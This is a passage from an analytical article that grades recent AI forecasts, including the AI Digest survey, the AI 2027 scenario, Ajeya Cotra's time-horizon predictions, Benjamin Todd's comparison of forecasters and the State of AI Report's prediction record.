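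(6.4 / 4.7) × (4.75 / 3.4) = 1.36 × 1.40 = 1.9.

The median forecast was too low for two reasons. It started from an outdated baseline, and it implied that revenue would grow 3.4-fold during 2025, when it actually grew 4.75-fold. Even with the right starting figure, 3.4-fold growth would have left the forecast well short.

About a third of respondents also gave 80% intervals. The result fell within the intervals of 87% of these respondents on SWE-bench Verified, 70% on Cybench and only 58% on revenue.

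The survey also asked whether OpenAI would raise its ratings of how dangerous its models were in four areas. The median respondent gave a 60% chance of a higher rating for cybersecurity, 65% for autonomy and 30% for chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. All three ratings rose, and OpenAI dropped the fourth area, persuasion. The Brier score for the three is 0.26, slightly worse than answering 50% each time. But the weapons result is debatable, because OpenAI had replaced its rating system in April 2025 and the organisers said the following month that they could no longer resolve the question. Without it, the score is 0.14.

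Public concern rose much less than expected. The median respondent predicted that 2% of Americans would name computers or advancing technology as the country's most important problem, and about 0.6% did.

The enthusiasts in this survey underestimated how much customers would pay for AI and overestimated how much the public would worry about it. The survey therefore gives little support to the common view that enthusiasts overestimate AI's effect on the economy.

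### How the AI 2027 scenario is graded

In April 2025 the AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group, published *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario of the following years with figures for revenue, computing and coding ability. In the scenario, AI systems take over AI research in 2027. Its authors include Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland, the forecaster who analysed his own misses in the Hypermind contest.

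Unlike most forecasts, which give a number for a date, a scenario describes a whole path, so one can measure how fast reality is moving along it. AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026) expresses this speed as a multiplier, where 1 means that reality is moving at the scenario's pace and 0.5 means that it is moving half as fast.

OpenAI, for example, was valued at $300 billion when the scenario appeared. In the scenario, the leading company reaches $500 billion two months later, in June 2025. OpenAI took six months, reaching that value in October, so its value grew at about a third of the predicted pace. The scenario also has the best score on SWE-bench Verified rising from 72% to 85% by mid-2025. The actual best score was 74.5%, a gain of 2.5 points instead of 13, or about a fifth of the predicted pace.

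Some other measures did much better against the predictions. OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion at the end of 2025, against a prediction of $18 billion. Computing power grew mostly on schedule, though the authors' best guess was that no company had trained a model with much more compute than GPT-4.5, released in February 2025. AI sped up AI research by much less than predicted. The authors now think this is mainly because they overestimated the speed-up at the start of the scenario. Their new estimate for the end of 2025 is about what they originally assumed for that starting point.

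In February 2026 the authors put the overall pace at roughly 65%, but the figure depends on the averaging method. Averages over categories ran from 58% to 66%, while the 15 individual predictions have a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. Seven of the 15 were about computing power, which was close to schedule. The authors preferred to weight the categories equally because they consider computing power less informative about AI capabilities. This is reasonable, but they chose the weighting after seeing the results.

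One of the inputs also has two defensible values, depending on the comparison. METR's 80% time horizon was growing at 1.04 times the pace of a typical path that fits the scenario, taken from the scenario authors' 2025 model. It was growing at only 0.66 times the pace of the curve published with the scenario, but that curve contained an error.

To turn the multiplier into a forecast, one stretches the scenario's calendar. The scenario's year of rapid automation begins 21 months after publication and ends 33 months after it. At 65% of the pace these become

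21 / 0.65 = 32 months and 33 / 0.65 = 51 months,

or December 2027 and mid-2029. The authors then moved the dates back by six months to a year, because they expected computing power and research staff to grow more slowly.

### From 65% to 75%, and then a jump

By the summer of 2026 the estimate had risen. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) put the pace at 70% to 90%, depending on the measures used and how they were averaged, and used 75% for its projections. Part of the rise may come from no longer counting the benchmark predictions for mid-2025, since SWE-bench Verified had been among the slowest items in the first grading.

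The scenario's descriptive predictions for mid-2026 were less accurate than those for 2025. It predicted that China's government would merge the country's AI projects and concentrate its computing power, but its authors saw no sign of that. They also think that OpenAI and Anthropic have weaker security than the scenario's leading company. The scenario was closer on the gap between the best Chinese and American models, which it predicted would be about six months and was measured at about seven.

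A pace below 100% reflects a smaller forecasting error than it seems to. As Todd points out, the scenario shows what its authors considered the single most likely course of events, which came earlier than their median. Lifland, one of those authors, had a median of 2030 for a superhuman coder, while the scenario has one in March 2027. Taken literally, his median implies progress at about 35% to 40% of the scenario's pace, and actual progress has so far been faster than that, though slower than in the scenario.

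Kokotajlo and his colleagues have revised their forecasts often. Kokotajlo's median date for an "automated coder", an AI that a leading company would rather keep than its human programmers, moved later during 2025. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) then moved it from late 2029 to mid-2028, partly because of a lower estimate of how long time horizons take to double, which fell from 5.5 months to between 4 and 4.5. In August the median was November 2027.

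The largest revision came in November, after METR's estimate that progress at Anthropic had become 1.9 times as fast. METR guessed that AI itself caused some 80% of the increase, which means that AI alone multiplies the pace by

1 + 0.8 × (1.9 − 1) = 1.7.

Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, calculate that a speed-up of this size puts reality five months ahead of the scenario. They all now expect AI to surpass the best human AI researchers in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development. Less than three months earlier, their most aggressive model had put the chance of such a speed-up by November at under 4%.

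Either their model was badly wrong or METR's estimate is too high. Someone who believed the 4% would need evidence favouring the speed-up by 24 to 1 to reach even odds. METR's estimate is too uncertain to settle the question alone. But their model was untested, so nobody should have taken its 4% at face value, and they also cite several other trends that point to similar dates. The scenario is behind schedule on the broad grading from August and ahead on one important but uncertain measure from November.

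### Ajeya Cotra's forecast of time horizons

Ajeya Cotra, a forecasting researcher who now works at METR, came third in the AI Digest survey. Cotra still overestimated progress on every benchmark except FrontierMath and greatly underestimated revenue, forecasting $17 billion. On 14 January 2026, Cotra published new forecasts on the blog Planned Obsolescence. The most closely watched was for the longest 50% time horizon that METR would report by the end of the year.

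The record then was 4 hours 50 minutes, for Claude Opus 4.5, a model from late November 2025. The end of 2026 was just over 13 months after its release. The two growth rates in METR's data give very different answers:

| Doubling time | Calculation | Horizon at the end of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 7 months (2019 to early 2025) | 4.83 × 2^(13.2/7) | 18 hours |
| 4 months (2024 onwards) | 4.83 × 2^(13.2/4) | 48 hours |

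Cotra's median forecast was 24 hours, with a 20th percentile of 15 hours and an 80th of about 40. The median corresponds to a doubling time of 5.7 months. Cotra had started from the long-run trend and raised the forecast a little to allow for the faster one. Continuing the faster trend would have given a value above the 80th percentile, although that trend had held for about two years by January.

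Seven weeks later, Cotra abandoned the forecast in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026). Claude Opus 4.6, released two and a half months after Opus 4.5, had an estimated time horizon of about 12 hours. The 95% interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, so the estimate alone was weak evidence. The results on individual tasks were more persuasive. Of the 19 software tasks in METR's collection that would take a person more than eight hours, Opus 4.6 solved 14 at least some of the time and four reliably. With ten months left in the year, Cotra no longer found it plausible that AI would still fail half the time at 24-hour tasks, and guessed that the true horizon would pass 100 hours by December. Going from 12 hours to 100 in ten months requires a doubling every 3.3 months.

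Cotra also doubted that such a horizon would mean much. A one-hour task, such as finding the cause of a failed test, is hard to divide among several people, but a task of several months is usually divided into pieces that each take days or weeks. If AI agents can do the pieces and manage the division, a model that reliably completes 80-hour tasks could work on projects of almost any length. Cotra thinks this probably won't fully work, because people on a long project benefit from understanding all of it.

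By November the best public models had reached up to 27 hours. This doesn't show that the January median of 24 was more accurate than Cotra's March figure of 100, because METR measured the 27 hours on new, harder tasks, and a horizon depends on the tasks. Cotra's figure referred to tasks like those in the older set, which could no longer measure such long horizons reliably, so nobody can say what today's models would have scored on them.

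The January forecast is easier to grade because it was about whatever METR would report, and Cotra had noted in advance that METR would need new tasks, which would change the mix. On that wording, 27 hours is slightly above the median and well inside the range, though METR could still report something longer before the end of December. If the measurement method changes in the meantime, a forecaster's original prediction can turn out closer than one revised because of strong early evidence.

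### Ten tasks and an older assumption

In January Cotra also made two forecasts in each of five areas: an easier task with about an 80% chance of being within AI's reach by the end of 2026, and a harder one with about a 20% chance. Planned Obsolescence (2026) has Cotra's review of them as of 13 August:

| Area | Easier task (80%) | Harder task (20%) |
|---|---|---|
| Playing games | Play Pokémon as well as a ten-year-old: done | Match a top player at Slay the Spire 2: not done |
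| Organising | Plan a child's birthday party: unclear | Plan a wedding for 100 guests: not done |
| Video | Make a coherent four-minute video: close | Make a ten-minute film of festival standard: not done |
| Making games | Make a simple two-hour visual novel: probably done | Make an excellent ten-hour text game: not done |
| Mathematics | Solve the hardest problem at the 2026 Olympiad: done | Write a paper fit for a top journal: done "in spirit" |

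Cotra concluded that AI was reaching these milestones 30% to 50% faster than predicted. The number of successes alone is weaker evidence of this, because the stated probabilities add up to five by the end of the year, or about three by mid-August if successes come evenly, and Cotra counted about four. Several of the verdicts also depend on judgment, and Cotra relied heavily on two AI models to reach them. The tasks are unusually easy to specify, which Cotra acknowledges makes them easier for AI than most work.

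The tasks differ more than the average suggests. Mathematics ran far ahead of the forecast, while planning a wedding remained well out of reach.

Cotra's best-known forecast, a 2020 report on when transformative AI might arrive, compared the computing needed to train such a system, estimated partly from the human brain, with the computing that developers could afford. Hardware prices were one of its main inputs. Cotra assumed that the computing a dollar buys would double every 2.5 years, which fitted the record for graphics processors up to 2021 almost exactly. At the 49% annual growth in the newer series for AI chips, a dollar would have bought 7.3 times as much computing in 2025 as in 2020, compared with four times under Cotra's assumption.

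An error of less than a factor of two over five years is small compared with the growth in training compute, which has come mainly from larger budgets. The record so far supports Cotra's assumption about prices, though the assumption seems to have been slightly cautious for chips designed for AI.

### Forecasts for the end of 2026

AI Digest repeated its survey in January 2026. AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* lists benchmark scores, revenue, the speed-up from AI tools and public opinion among its subjects. The answers are due at the end of the year. Forecasts from other sources for the same date can already be compared with the latest results:

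| Measure | Forecast for the end of 2026 | Latest result |
|---|---|---|
| 50% time horizon | Cotra: 24 hours | up to 27 hours (November, new tasks) |
| 80% time horizon | Panel experts: 3.4 hours; superforecasters: 3.5; public: 3; Todd: 6 | 3.1 hours (May) |
| Epoch Capabilities Index | Cotra: 169 | 162.5 (1 September) |
| FrontierMath | Todd: 32% | 94% (September) |
| LiveCodeBench Pro | Todd: 23% | 53% (end of 2025) |
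| Revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters: $90 billion | $100 billion (July) |
| The same, with xAI | Cotra: $110 billion | at least $100 billion (July) |

The panel is LEAP, and its medians for the 80% horizon come from the Forecasting Research Institute. Cotra's figure for the capabilities index comes almost entirely from extrapolating the trend, since the record was 154 in January and had been growing by 15.5 points a year. It is also the only figure in the table that still looks like it might be too high.

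Todd gives a higher LiveCodeBench Pro score for the end of 2025 than the 33% the panel's organisers reported, but the problem set is so small that the difference is only three problems.

### Todd's comparison of forecasters

Benjamin Todd, who writes about the arrival of human-level AI and joined the LEAP panel in August 2025, made the FrontierMath and LiveCodeBench forecasts. In October 2026 Todd published the comparison of forecasts with 18 months of AI progress, in which AI experts underestimated progress less than superforecasters and the public did. Todd's own forecasts also underestimated it. Only the leaders of AI companies were mostly too optimistic, and only slightly. Todd's rule of thumb is that what they said would happen within six months took between six and 18 months.

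In a March 2025 article, Todd argued that human-level AI by 2030 was a real possibility, and critics said the article repeated company hype. Todd now counts about three of the article's rough projections for the end of 2026 as on track and three or four as too slow. Todd also made five formal forecasts for the panel, of which three are within the stated intervals and two were much too low. Only the revenue forecast, with a median of $225 billion for the leading companies, may prove too high.

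Todd's explanation also fits Cotra's forecast of 24 hours. In early 2025 it was unclear whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, so Todd often forecast a value halfway between the old trend and the new one. This is a sensible way to choose a single number under uncertainty, but if the faster trend continues, every forecast made this way will underestimate progress. Several such misses therefore reflect one mistaken judgment about the trend.

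AI's progress in mathematics surprised nearly everyone. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median estimate for when AI would solve a famous open problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize Problems, was about 2054. AI appears to have solved one of them, the Navier–Stokes problem, in September 2026, though formal validation could take several years. Todd had given only a 7% chance of such a result by December 2027, having expected a larger gap between solving hard problems with known answers and finding new ideas. Eric Schmidt, formerly Google's chief executive, did predict such a breakthrough in July 2025, but the AI critic Gary Marcus called his forecast "pure fantasy".

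The comparison has several weaknesses. Todd chose which questions to include, and people did not all answer the same ones on the same dates. As with the panel's longer-range questions, a forecast for the end of 2026 can so far be proved wrong only if it was too low. The comparison covers one period of unusually fast progress, so any group that habitually expects rapid change would have done well.

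### What company leaders predicted

Todd's favourable view of company leaders is the hardest part to check, because they seldom state predictions precisely. AI Forecast Ledger, an anonymous website that logs prominent predictions, gives a less favourable record in *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026). By August it had settled five of twelve predictions and counted four as missed, three of them by company leaders. Anthropic's Dario Amodei had expected AI to write 90% of code by 2025, Elon Musk had expected AI smarter than any human by the end of 2025, and OpenAI's Sam Altman had expected AI agents to join the workforce that year.

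The two accounts are compatible, since a forecast can miss its deadline and still come true within Todd's 18 months. But five verdicts are a very small sample, and the site picks what it calls the loudest predictions, which are likely to be the boldest.

The verdicts also depend on how graders interpret a prediction's wording. The *AI 2027* scenario predicted that AI systems would function more like employees in 2025, and the AI Futures Project graded that passage as fairly accurate. Altman's very similar prediction counts as a miss in the ledger. Neither prediction defined how many agents, or what kind of work, would be enough to make it correct.

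### Eight years of predictions in the State of AI Report

The State of AI Report, an annual review of the field, avoids some of this vagueness. Since 2018, each edition has ended with up to ten predictions for the next twelve months, most of which name an event or a threshold. The following edition grades them. Of the 69 predictions graded so far, 33 were right, 13 were partly right and 23 were wrong. The success rate is 48% if only fully right predictions count, and 57% if partly right ones count as half.

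The best year was 2019, with four hits out of six. The latest set, from 2025, had two hits and five partials out of ten. Swings of this size are normal with so few predictions. Even across all 69 predictions, chance alone would make the share of hits vary by about six percentage points either way.

In the predictions made up to 2024, the report did better on what companies would build and sell (75%, with half credit) than on investment or geopolitics (38% each). The last two figures rest on four predictions each. Many of the missed predictions came true after their deadlines. In 2023, for example, the report predicted that someone would spend more than $1 billion training a single model within a year. That counted as a miss in 2024, but developers later passed the mark. This resembles Todd's finding about company leaders. The same forecaster can therefore look poor on a one-year deadline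 and good on a three-year one.

The forecasters grade their own predictions and publish their reasons, so readers can dispute the grades. For 2025, they predicted that a Chinese laboratory would overtake the American ones on a major leaderboard. They graded this as correct because the Chinese model Kimi K3 took first place on a web development leaderboard in July 2026, though they noted that it did not lead overall. A stricter grader might have marked the prediction only partly correct.

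A hit rate of 48% also doesn't show whether the predictions were skillful. The report states a preference for unlikely events, such as a particular takeover collapsing. Being right about half of them is excellent if such events happen one time in five, but no better than guessing if they happen half the time. The predictions come without probabilities, so nobody can calculate a Brier score or tell which case applies.
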